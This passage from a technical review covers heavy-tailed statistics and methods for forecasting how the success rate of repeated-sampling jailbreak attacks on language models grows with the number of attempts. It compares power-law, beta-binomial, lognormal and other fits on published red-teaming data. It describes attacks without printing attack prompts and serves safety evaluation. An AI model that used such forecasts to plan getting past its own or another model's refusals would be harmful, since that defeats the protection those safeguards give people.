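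In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) ran the standard tests on 928 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4% met their strictest criteria, which include a good fit, no better-fitting alternative and an exponent c between 1 and 2, while 49% did not meet even the weakest. The lognormal fit better than the power law in 48% of networks and worse in 12%, with the rest undecided. Even the exponential, which has no heavy tail, fit better more often than it fit worse. The tests also favored the power law, because they compared the distributions only on the part of each tail where the power law fit best.

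Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, had objected to an earlier version of this work that nobody should expect a pure power law from messy data, just as nobody expects Newton's laws to look perfect on a planet with friction. They use a wider definition that is common in statistics,

P(X > x) = ℓ(x) x^(−c),

where ℓ is any function that varies slowly, meaning that ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 for every fixed t as x grows. A logarithm qualifies. They applied three estimators of c to 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes, and 49% of the undirected ones counted as power laws. Their threshold accepted any c below 4, a limit they call completely arbitrary, so the two papers disagree less about the data than their titles suggest.

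No hypothesis test can check whether a tail meets the wider definition, a serious drawback that Voitalov and colleagues themselves emphasise. The function ℓ can have any shape up to any finite size, so a finite sample can never show whether the tail eventually becomes a power law. Convergence can also be very slow. If ℓ is ln x, the local exponent is c − 1/ln x, which is still 0.14 below its limit at x = 1,000 and 0.07 below it at x = 1,000,000. Knowing that an attack curve will eventually become a power law is therefore little help in extrapolating it from 10,000 attempts to 100,000.

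Holme thinks one of the two camps describes finite networks as they are, while the other asks what a network would become if it kept growing by the same process. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) takes the second view. It compares networks with smaller samples of their own nodes and finds that, in many of them, the departures from a power law change with size as they should if they come from the network being finite. That is reasonable evidence about how networks grow, but a safety forecast concerns a finite number of attempts or queries, so the shape of the curve over that range matters more than its limit at infinity.

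### Data that are not independent

The standard tests assume that values are drawn independently. Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, generated artificial sequences in which each value depended on the one before, although the long-run distribution was an exact power law. The usual procedure rejected the power law almost every time. Dependent values carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so they deviate more from the true distribution than the test allows for. Here, 100,000 values carried only about as much information as 245 independent ones. The estimated exponents also varied much more than their standard errors implied.

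Gerlach and Altmann's remedy is to shuffle the data, keep a random subset no larger than the effective number of independent values, and run the usual tests on many such subsets. They tried it on 59,555 earthquakes in Southern California, testing whether magnitudes follow an exponential law. This is equivalent to a power law in the amplitude of shaking, because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. Using the full data set, they rejected the law. But earthquakes cluster, and they estimated that the dependence lasts for up to 791 consecutive events, which leaves about 75 effective values. With subsets that small, they could no longer reject the law.

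This result gives the power law little support, because with 75 values the procedure could hardly have rejected an exponential or a lognormal either. Gerlach and Altmann state that failing to reject a law never confirms it, and the links of the Internet failed their test even after the correction. The earthquake result still shows that a large sample can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion if the values depend on each other. Losses from software failures probably have the same problem, since one flaw in a widely used product can harm thousands of customers at once.

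### Average harm

For a power-law distribution, the mean is x_min × c/(c − 1) when c is above 1. When c is 1 or less (a density exponent of 2 or less), the mean is infinite. The average of any sample is still finite, but it doesn't converge as the sample grows. With c = 0.8, it tends to rise by a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in the number of events, because larger samples tend to include more extreme values.

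When c is just above 1, the mean exists, but most sample averages fall below it. With c = 1.1, the mean is 11 times the minimum. Half of that mean comes from events more than 1,000 times the minimum, and only one event in 2,000 is that large. A sample of 200 events has about a one in ten chance of including one. Without one, the sample average will typically be half the true mean or less. The usual standard error is not a reliable measure of how far off the average is, because the variance is infinite for any c up to 2.

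The ten invented losses average $5.4 million. But the interval for c estimated from them includes 1.5, where the mean is $3 million, and every value from 0.36 to 1, where the mean is infinite.

Every real harm has an upper limit, so its mean is finite, but the mean can depend on where the tail stops. Clauset and colleagues estimated c at 0.7 for the intensity of wars from 1816 to 1980, measured in battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries. The mean for wars in the fitted tail is about 19 if the power law stops at the worst war in the data, with 382 deaths per 10,000, and about 57 if it continues to the logical limit of 10,000. The data can't show which limit is right because they include no war between the two.

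Data breaches are a closer analogy to harms from AI. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) analysed 2,253 publicly reported breaches in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They fitted more than 20 distributions to the number of records exposed, and only the lognormal passed a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, with p = 0.21. That p-value may be too high, because they appear to have used the standard version of the test, which assumes that the parameters were not estimated from the same data. Breaches of more than a million records also deviated from the fitted curve. An earlier analysis of only the tail of a related data set found a power law, which Edwards and colleagues consider indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal.

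A lognormal's mean is always finite but can still be hard to estimate. For malicious breaches, the fitted lognormal has a median of 3,141 records and a mean of about 680,000, and 95% of breaches are smaller than the mean. Varying only the spread parameter across its 95% interval changes the mean by a factor of three.

The choice between the curves still matters. A power law that matches this lognormal at 1 million and 10 million records has c = 0.75, so its mean is infinite. At a billion records, it gives about four times the lognormal's probability.

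Yearly totals are just as unreliable. The security company Symantec reported a 493% rise in exposed records from 2012 to 2013. Part of that rise came from one breach first reported as 200 million records. Correcting that figure to 3.1 million cut the increase to 282%. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches with no underlying trend, the total rose by that much from one year to the next 17.6% of the time. Using statistical models, they found no trend in the size or frequency of breaches over the decade.

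They also forecast a 16% chance of a malicious breach of at least 130 million records by September 2018. Equifax disclosed a breach of more than 140 million records in September 2017. One such event doesn't refute a 16% forecast, but it happened in the part of the tail where the lognormal already fitted worst.

The unit used to measure harm can matter as much as the distribution fitted to it. Edwards and colleagues used two cost models, one with a flat $201 per record and one in which cost rises as the 0.76 power of the number of records. The first gave an upper estimate of $179 billion for total cost over three years, and the second gave $19.9 billion. If the number of records had a power-law tail with c = 0.9, costs under the second model would have a tail with c = 0.9/0.76, or about 1.2. The mean cost would then be finite even though the mean number of records was infinite.

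### Which tests carry over to success curves

If T is the number of attempts it takes to break a prompt, the survival rate after N attempts is the share of prompts with T above N, so a survival curve is a cumulative plot of T. Fitting a line to it on log-log axes is therefore the same method as fitting a line to a cumulative plot of sizes. The fitted exponent is often reasonable, but the regression's error bar is unreliable because the points are not independent. A prompt that breaks on the 50th attempt also counts as broken at 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Plotting the curve at 10,000 values of N instead of 20 would add almost no information but would shrink the error bar about twentyfold.

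The procedure does carry over if the data are the prompts instead of the points on the curve. Each broken prompt contributes a value of T, and each survivor contributes a lower bound on T, the length of the test. In the formula for c, the numerator then counts only the prompts that broke, while the sum of logarithms also includes the survivors, each at the number of attempts where the test stopped. In the attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 94 of the 159 requests survived 100 attempts and 35 survived 10,000, so about 59 broke in between. The exponent of 0.21 over that range has a standard error of about 0.03.

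The search for a minimum, the goodness-of-fit test and the likelihood ratio can all use the same list of T values, as long as the artificial data sets stop at the same number of attempts as the real test. But with only 59 broken requests, a wrong curve would often pass. If the benchmark contains several versions of the same request, the effective sample size is even smaller.

The formula for c is meaningless for many-shot curves and capability trends. In a many-shot experiment, for example, the researcher chooses how many shots to put in a prompt, and chosen numbers have no distribution to test. Researchers can still simulate data from the fitted curve, refit the curve to the simulated data, and check whether the real points stray further from their fit than the simulated points do from theirs. They can also compare rival curves by their likelihoods. Both methods need a realistic model of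 the scatter, including any errors the points share. Researchers often use the same questions for every point, so if those questions happen to be unusually easy, all the points shift together.

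## Estimating the attempts curve from a small sample

Running thousands of attempts on every prompt is expensive, so researchers often make 10 or 100 and extrapolate, usually by fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this line predicts badly when samples are small. The paper instead estimates how difficulty varies across prompts and calculates the curve from that. Its metric, pass@k, is the share of problems solved within k attempts, which is equivalent to ASR@N.

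### Up to the number of attempts made

Suppose a researcher makes n attempts on a prompt and s of them succeed. An unbiased estimate of the chance that N attempts would include at least one success is

1 − C(n − s, N) / C(n, N),

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of N recorded attempts that contain only failures. Any particular group fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^N, so the average over groups has that expected value too. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced this combinatorial estimator in 2021 to score models that write code. Averaging it over prompts gives an estimate of ASR@N.

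If one of 100 attempts succeeds, half of all groups of 50 attempts include that success, so the estimate at N = 50 is 50%. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − s/n)^N, gives 39% and is too low on average. The binomial coefficients quickly become enormous, so *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* gives code that computes their ratio by multiplying the s factors (1 − N/i) for i from n − s + 1 to n.

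The estimator is unbiased only if the researcher fixes n in advance. If the researcher stops at the first success, the observed success rate s/n averages 4.7% on a prompt whose true rate is 1%, because runs that succeed early by luck have a very high s/n and pull up the average.

It also stops working when N exceeds n, because you can't choose 101 attempts from a sample of 100. The obvious formula still gives an estimate there, but often a poor one. Among prompts with p = 0.01, 37% will show no success in 100 attempts, and the formula estimates their success rate as zero for any number of further attempts. Its overall estimate at 1,000 attempts is therefore about 63%, when the true rate is 99.996%.

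### What goes wrong with a straight line

Hughes and colleagues fitted a line relating log(−log ASR) to log N. Kazdan and colleagues cite them as an example of the usual regression, but write it without the second logarithm, as a line relating −log(ASR) to log N. The two fits extrapolate very differently. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with success rates of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, a line in log(ASR) predicts 108% at 100,000 attempts. The fit with the second logarithm predicts 88% and can never exceed 100%, because exp(−aN^(−b)) is always below 1.

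Kazdan and colleagues often got impossible rates above 100% in their tests, and they reduced these to 100% before calculating errors. Their results are therefore strong evidence against a line in log(ASR) but give little evidence of how the version used by Hughes and colleagues would have done on the same samples. The other criticisms apply more widely.

One fault is that the points on the line are not independent, just as points on a cumulative plot are not. If two of ten attempts on a prompt succeed, the combinatorial estimate is 20% at N = 1 and 78% at N = 5, both calculated from the same two successes. Kazdan and colleagues prove that, for a single prompt with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one N determines the estimate at any other, as long as neither has reached 100%. With many prompts, a lucky sample can still shift the whole curve while leaving it smooth, so a close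 fit is weak evidence that the line is in the right place. This fault affects both versions equally.

The points also differ in how noisy they are, which violates the equal-variance assumption of ordinary least squares. Suppose a researcher makes 100 attempts on each of 100 prompts, all with p = 0.01. The standard deviation of the estimated success rate is 0.1 percentage points at N = 1 and 4.8 points at N = 100. Taking the logarithm once happens to remove most of this difference, because the standard deviations are 10% and 8% of the success rates. Taking it a second time makes the noise unequal again, with a standard deviation for log(−log ASR) of about 0.02 at N = 1 and 0.17 at N = 100. The noisiest points are therefore those closest to the range that the researcher wants to forecast.

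The most serious fault is that the early part of a curve can hide its tail. Kazdan and colleagues consider a survival rate that is the sum of two power laws, a large one that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. As an invented example, let

survival rate = 0.9/N + 0.05/N^0.2.

The table compares this curve with a straight line on log-log axes through its values at N = 1 and N = 10.

| Attempts | 0.9/N | 0.05/N^0.2 | True survival rate | Straight line |
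|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5.0% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 3.2% | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.90% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

The line has an exponent of 0.89, while the curve's exponent eventually settles at 0.2. The slow term becomes larger than the fast one only at about 37 attempts, so it has little effect on the results of a test with ten attempts per prompt. At 1,000 attempts, the true survival rate is nearly seven times the forecast. Dropping the first five points, as Hughes and colleagues did, barely helps here, because a line through N = 6 and N = 10 still predicts only 0.28%.

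This criticism applies to the version with the second logarithm, which approximates a line in the survival rate once most attacks succeed. The line in log(ASR) has a more basic problem, because a power law that rises without limit can't describe a success rate that levels off at or below 100%. Kazdan and colleagues add that some data sets may not follow a power law at all, which no improvement to the regression would fix.

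### Fitting the distribution of difficulty

The alternative is to model the counts themselves. A prompt with single-attempt success probability p gives s successes in n attempts with probability C(n, s) p^s (1 − p)^(n−s). Nobody knows p, so Kazdan and colleagues average this expression over a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The result is the beta-binomial likelihood,

C(n, s) B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β),

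where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). They multiply these probabilities over all the prompts and find the α and β that make the product largest. The closed formula for the survival rate of a beta distribution then gives the forecast at any N.

Each prompt enters the calculation once, so the fit has no correlated points. The number of attempts can differ between prompts, and prompts with more attempts contribute more information. The fit also remains valid if sampling stops at the first success, because a stopping rule that depends only on past results multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve α or β. The combinatorial estimator is less robust to this kind of stopping.

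Its main advantage is how it handles prompts with no successes. For such a prompt the likelihood reduces to B(α, n + β)/B(α, β), which is the survival rate the model predicts at n attempts. In the fit, 100 failures are therefore evidence that p is probably small, but they don't determine how small. Under Beta(0.4, 4), a prompt that has survived 100 attempts has an expected p of 0.38% and a 60% chance of breaking before the 1,000th, whereas the obvious formula would put that chance at zero.

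An earlier method, from *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, also fitted a distribution, but to the observed rates s/n. A rate of exactly zero is a problem for this method because a beta density at p = 0 is usually zero or infinite. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this by dividing the range of p into bins, with the lowest bin covering all values too small for the sample to measure, and fitting the distribution to the number of prompts in each bin. On artificial data with a known exponent, their estimate's relative error was about a tenth of the regression's.

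Kazdan and colleagues found that the binned fit is biased and attribute this to the bin widths. They drew 10,000 success probabilities from a uniform distribution and simulated 100 attempts at each. The binned fit put too much weight on the left tail, so it made the prompts look harder than they were. In forecasts, it consistently underestimated success at large N. The beta-binomial fit to the same data was much closer.

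Kazdan and colleagues also questioned the extra parameter that Schaeffer and colleagues had used for the highest success probability in the set. Schaeffer and colleagues had estimated it with a formula designed for uniform distributions, and had found the parameter essential for a good fit. Kazdan and colleagues derived a proper likelihood that includes the parameter, and found that the parameter did not improve predictions. Both findings can be true, because the parameter mainly describes the easiest prompts, which hardly affect survival after 1,000 attempts.

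A beta distribution with positive α and β has no prompts with p exactly zero, so its forecasts always approach 100% success as the number of attempts grows. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version with a lump of probability at zero. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same extension. Adding this lump lets the forecast level off below 100%, but the share of unbreakable prompts is hard to estimate from 100 attempts per prompt.

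### Spending attempts on the hard prompts

Since survival at 1,000 attempts depends almost entirely on the hard prompts, Kazdan and colleagues divide their attempts unevenly among the prompts. At each step, they take the prompts with the fewest successes so far and try the one with the fewest attempts. Once an attempt on a prompt succeeds, that prompt gets no more attempts until every other prompt has had a success too.

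They support the idea with a calculation for an idealised researcher who already knows every p and uses the obvious formula. With a large budget, the allocation that minimises the variance of the forecast is proportional to

√[p (1 − p)^(2N−1)].

The formula gives the most attempts to a prompt with p = 1/(2N), or 1 in 2,000 when N is 1,000. Such a prompt should receive about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with p = 0.01. The formula gives no attempts to a prompt with p = 0, whereas the practical rule gives many to such prompts because it can't identify them as unbreakable. Kazdan and colleagues only conjecture that uneven sampling also reduces the variance of the beta-binomial fit.

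They tested the rule on 64 artificial problems with uniformly distributed success probabilities and a budget of 256 attempts, an average of four per problem. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in the success rate at 1,000 attempts.

| Method of fitting | Attempts spread evenly | Attempts concentrated on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
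| Binned beta | 17 points | 5 points |

The choice of fit matters far more than the choice of sampling rule. The test also favours the beta-binomial fit, because a uniform distribution is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the model is exactly right. Even then, both of the fit's typical errors are larger than the survival rate being forecast, which averages only 0.1%.

In another artificial test, half of 100 problems had p = 0.3 and half were impossible, so the success rate should level off at 50%. Spreading attempts evenly across problems gave forecasts that were too high, because the impossible problems got too few attempts to show that they weren't merely hard. Concentrated sampling corrected this quickly. It helps least when most problems are hard, because there are few easy problems to take attempts from.

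Kazdan and colleagues also tested the methods on real data, using sets of 100 to 200 problems with 10,000 recorded attempts at each. They fitted the methods to small samples of the attempts, forecast the success rate at up to 1,000 attempts, and compared the forecasts with the rate calculated from all 10,000. The beta-binomial fit with concentrated sampling gave the closest forecasts on competition mathematics, programming problems and jailbreaks. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. Kazdan and colleagues could not tell from these data how much the sampling rule contributed and how much the fit did.

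The jailbreak comparison is harder to interpret than the others. Kazdan and colleagues describe its data as 10,000 attempts by Hughes and colleagues on each prompt from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. But Hughes and colleagues' published attack used HarmBench and stopped at the first success. The mathematics and programming data are a more reliable ground truth because they include a full 10,000 attempts per problem.

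### From 100 attempts to 1,000

In a test designed for jailbreaks, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of the 159 HarmBench requests for every combination of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They then randomly drew 100 of the attempts on each request, forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts, and repeated this five times.

Their framework, SABER, also starts from a beta distribution and offers three ways to make the forecast. SABER-Plugin inserts the fitted α and β into the large-N approximation,

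ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

SABER-Anchored begins with the success rate measured at n attempts and uses the fit only for the slope,

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) (n/N)^α.

SABER-Fit is the regression used by Hughes and colleagues, which needs no beta distribution.

With α = 0.4 and 26.4% of prompts surviving 100 attempts, the anchored formula multiplies 26.4% by 10^(−0.4) and predicts that 10.5% survive 1,000. The exact figure for a Beta(0.4, 4) set is 10.6%. Anchoring removes any error in β and starts the forecast at the correct survival rate even if the beta distribution fits badly. Feng and colleagues found the anchored formula the most accurate of the three methods in most cases. Plugin did better when extrapolating a modest distance from samples in which the number of attempts varied between requests. With an average of 50 attempts and a target of 200, its mean absolute error was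 0.8 points lower.

The abstract gives a mean absolute error of 1.66 points for the anchored estimator and 12.04 for the baseline. The introduction gives 1.25 for the anchored estimator, but the errors listed for the 12 combinations average 1.66, so the abstract is right. The next table converts half of those results into survival rates, using only those from the judge based on GPT-4.1 mini, which was the more sceptical of the two.

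| Attack | Model | True survival at 1,000 | Baseline forecast | SABER-Anchored forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1 mini | 27.8% | 41.1% | 30.0% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Random text variations | GPT-4.1 mini | 11.4% | 33.0% | 17.5% |
| Random text variations | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 34.6% | 11.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 1.6% | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 26.7% | 9.4% |

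The improvement over the baseline is large, but the baseline is weak because it uses the obvious formula, 1 − (1 − s/n)^N, which treats every request with no successes as unbreakable. A comparison with the regression, which researchers do use, would be more informative, but the headline figures don't include one.

The average also hides some large relative errors in the survival rate, which was below 2% in five of the 12 combinations. For random text variations against GPT-4.1 mini, the forecast survival rate was about one and a half times the true rate. Nine of the 12 forecasts underestimated the success rate and two overestimated it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but have not explained it. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer because they make the model look safer than it is.

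They also turned the formula round to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a 95% success rate. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. None of these is far beyond the 200 attempts already made, and longer forecasts are much more sensitive to α. If 26.4% of prompts survive 100 attempts, reaching 95% takes about 6,400 attempts with α = 0.4 and about 26,000 with α = 0.3. (The paper's commentary on this formula has the effect backwards, with a small α meaning that risk grows quickly.)

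### What the methods assume

All these methods assume that attempts are independent and have a fixed success probability p. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the methods therefore don't cover attackers who learn from failures. The tests can't show how much this matters, because every recorded attempt came from an attack that doesn't learn.

The distributional methods also assume that a beta distribution describes the prompts. Feng and colleagues checked this with two goodness-of-fit tests on each of their 12 combinations. Nine passed, one was marginal and two failed. The marginal case, random text variations against GPT-4.1 mini, also had the largest forecasting error, at 6 points. With only 159 requests, passing the tests is only mild evidence that the assumption holds.

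More prompts would make the check stricter, but only up to a limit set by the number of attempts per prompt. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per prompt identify only the first n moments of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. The survival rate at N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N, which depends on the first N moments. So when N is larger than n, different distributions can fit the data perfectly and still give different forecasts, however many prompts the researcher adds.

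Suppose one set of prompts has per-attempt success probabilities p spread uniformly between 0 and 1, while in another set half the prompts have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789. With three attempts per prompt, both sets give 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes equally often, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. But the survival rate, the share of prompts with no success so far, follows a power law only in the uniform set. At 10 attempts it is 9.1% in the uniform set and 4.7% in the other, and at 100 attempts it is 1% and about two in a hundred billion.

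Singh and Singh measured this ambiguity on four public data sets with 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated the lowest and highest survival rates at 1,000 attempts that are compatible with the counts from 16 or 64 attempts. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and CodeContests contains competition programming problems.

| Problems and model | Survival at 1,000 from all the data | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
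|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

Sixteen attempts per problem barely narrow the range of possible answers for MATH, while 64 narrow it to within a few percent. These ranges assume that the researcher knows the exact probability of each count, which would require a benchmark with infinitely many problems. Real benchmarks have one or two hundred, which adds considerable uncertainty.

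Fitting a beta distribution selects one curve from the possible range, but not always an accurate one. Fitted to the counts from 64 attempts, the distribution overstated survival at 1,000 attempts by 6% to 43% on three of the four data sets. On GSM8K, it predicted 0.001% survival when the true figure was about 0.2%. Of the 127 GSM8K problems, 126 had success rates above 20% and one had a rate of 13 in 10,000. A beta distribution that matches the easy problems has almost no left tail, so the fit in effect left out the hard one. By the error measure that Kazdan and colleagues used, this forecast would count as excellent, because the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts was off by only 0.2 percentage points.

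Making more attempts doesn't necessarily fix this. Kazdan and colleagues prove that, with more attempts on a fixed set of problems, their forecast converges to that of the best-fitting beta distribution, which they warn may not be the true success rate. The combinatorial estimator does converge to the true rate, but it needs at least N attempts on each problem.

This complicates the choice of how to divide a fixed number of attempts among prompts. For a Beta(0.4, 4) set and 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues found that α is most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. In their jailbreak data, the split made little difference at about 8,000 attempts. The average error was 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 attempts each and 2.15 points for 159 requests with 50 each. Testing many prompts a few times each is efficient if the beta distribution is right. If it is wrong, ten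 attempts per prompt still give a precise estimate of α but very little chance of noticing the mistake. Making 200 attempts per prompt improves that chance, with almost no loss of accuracy in the jailbreak data.

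## Other curves that fit the same data and predict differently

The beta distribution is one assumption about how many very hard prompts there are, and recent papers use others. They are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale of difficulty, ln(1/p), where p is a prompt's single-attempt success probability. If survival follows a power law in the number of attempts, the density of prompts falls exponentially along that scale. A lognormal distribution of p makes it fall like the tail of a bell curve, which leaves far fewer extremely hard prompts. There could also be a maximum difficulty. These assumptions can agree closely over the first 100 attempts and still give very different survival rates at 10,000.

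The local exponent shows the difference most directly. After N attempts, it is about N times the chance that the next attempt breaks a prompt that has survived so far. In the Beta(0.4, 4) set, that chance is 0.38% after 100 failures, so the local exponent is 0.38. The exponent stays constant only if the chance halves whenever the number of attempts doubles. If the chance falls more slowly, the exponent rises, and a power law overstates how many prompts will survive.

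### A minimum success probability

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, multiply the power law by an exponential:

survival rate ~ A Γ(ν + 1) N^(−ν) e^(−μN).

The formula rests on an assumption about the safest prompts. Let s = 1 − p be the chance that one response to a prompt is safe. Halder and colleagues assume that s has an upper limit of e^(−μ), and that the share of prompts near this limit follows a power law,

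P(s ≥ e^(−μ) (1 − ε)) ≈ A ε^ν for small ε.

They prove that the survival formula follows from this assumption for large N. A prompt with s = e^(−μ) (1 − ε) survives N attempts with probability e^(−μN) (1 − ε)^N, which is close to e^(−μN) e^(−εN). The first factor is the same for every prompt, and averaging the second over the prompts gives A Γ(ν + 1) N^(−ν), by the same integral that produces the ordinary power law.

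If μ is zero, some prompts come arbitrarily close to unbreakable, and the formula reduces to the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues derived. If μ is 0.001, every prompt has at least a 0.1% chance of breaking on each attempt. The local exponent is ν + μN, so it stays close to ν at first and later grows in proportion to N.

Halder and colleagues argue that adversarial text added to a prompt can raise this minimum above zero. They sampled many responses from Llama and OLMo models, with and without text from two automated attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN, and used Mistral 7B as the judge. −log(ASR) followed a power law without the added text, but the log-log plot bent downwards when the text was included. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports qualitatively similar behaviour in models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. However, the plot for a model the paper calls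 GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed nearly straight under attack, while the plot for Llama 3.2 3B curved strongly.

Halder and colleagues also built a theoretical model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which the added text acts like a magnetic field. A weak field leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, while a strong one gives every prompt some chance of an unsafe response. A simple mechanism can therefore make the assumption true, but the model is not evidence that language models work that way.

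The bend is good evidence against a pure power law for those attacks, but weaker evidence for this formula. The lognormal also bends, as does any average over a finite number of prompts.

### A lognormal spread of difficulty

In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli models a jailbreak as a random jump over an energy barrier. A prompt with success probability p has a barrier of height E = −ln p, so a barrier of 4.4 corresponds to a success probability of 1.2%. His full model has five constants and also covers an attacker who samples several responses to each variation of a prompt. With one response per variation, the model depends only on the mean m and standard deviation σ of the barriers. He assumes the barriers are approximately normally distributed across prompts, which makes p approximately lognormal.

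The survival rate is then the average of exp(−N e^(−E)) over the prompts. This average has no simple closed form, but for large N Biroli derives the approximation

local exponent ≈ W/σ² + W / [2(1 + W)²],

where W is the solution of W e^W = σ² N e^(−m). W grows roughly as the logarithm of N, so the exponent does too, and never settles. For very large N, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3/σ².

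For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the fitted mean m is 4.40 and the spread σ is 1.76. At 100 attempts, σ² N e^(−m) is 3.80, W is 1.17, and the local exponent is 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. At 10,000 attempts, W is 4.45 and the exponent is 1.44 + 0.07 = 1.51. The same approximation gives survival rates of 37% at 100 attempts and 0.42% at 10,000.

The table compares this curve with two others that have the same value and slope at 100 attempts. The last two columns use the formula of Halder and colleagues with the invented values ν = 0.4 and μ = 0.001.

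| Attempts | Power law, exponent 0.50 | Lognormal | Its local exponent | Power law times exponential | Its local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 0.50 | 37% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 7.1% | 0.96 | 6.0% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.7% | 0.42% | 1.51 | 0.0003% | 10.4 |

At 10,000 attempts, the power law predicts nearly nine times as many survivors as the lognormal. The two curved forms are hard to tell apart at 1,000 attempts, but at 10,000 their predictions differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

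The lognormal and power-law predictions are much closer when σ is large. A lognormal curve through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000 has a σ of about 4.4. It predicts that 10% of requests will have no successful attempt after 100,000 tries, and 4% after a million. The power law that Hughes and colleagues use, drawn through the same two points, predicts 12% and 7%. We can't tell from two points which curve is right, but the choice makes little difference to a tenfold extrapolation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

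### Biroli's test at 10,000 attempts

Biroli used the first 400 prompts of AdvBench and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct. For each prompt he made 100 random variations, sampled 300 responses to each, and fitted the model to the results. He then ran a separate attack with 10,000 variations and one response to each, and compared the survival rate with the forecasts.

Two automatic judges labelled every response: Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier from IBM, and a stricter classifier from the HarmBench project. A third set of labels counted a response as a success only if both judges did. The next table shows the typical factor by which each forecast missed the survival rate between 100 and 10,000 attempts, so a perfect forecast would score 1. These factors are converted from Biroli's average errors in the base-10 logarithm. The beta column shows the model that Feng and colleagues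 use.

| Model | Labels | Lognormal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Both agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Both agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The lognormal does best in every row, and on the 7B model the beta does no better overall than the power law. The lognormal also does better on new prompts. When Biroli fitted each distribution to a random half of the prompts and forecast the other half, the lognormal's forecasts were typically off by 5% to 16% under the two stricter sets of labels, and the beta's by 27% to 61%.

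But the "100 attempts" behind the lognormal fit were 100 variations of each prompt with 300 responses to each. That is 30,000 responses per prompt, three times as many as in the attack it was forecasting. Only seven of the 400 prompts had no successes on the 7B model under Granite's labels, so the data covered almost the whole range of difficulty that matters at 10,000 attempts. The test is therefore good evidence that a lognormal describes these prompts better than a beta, but it doesn't show that a researcher with 100 responses per prompt could make the same forecast.

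The attack also differs from the one Hughes and colleagues ran. Most of Biroli's experiments add random noise to a language model's numerical representation of the prompt, which requires access to the model's internals. He also tried random changes to the text on 100 prompts, and his statistical model again matched the success rates within the range of the fit. But he did not run that attack to 10,000 variations, so the case against a power law for the original text attack is indirect.

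The measured local exponents are more informative than the average errors. On the 3B model with Granite's labels, the exponent rises from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no plateau. The upper end of that rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hardest prompt in the set begins to dominate there. The 7B model is a cleaner test, because no single prompt accounts for more than half of the measured survival rate up to 5,000 attempts. The predicted values below for Granite's labels come from the formula above with the published mean and spread, and those for HarmBench's labels are Biroli's.

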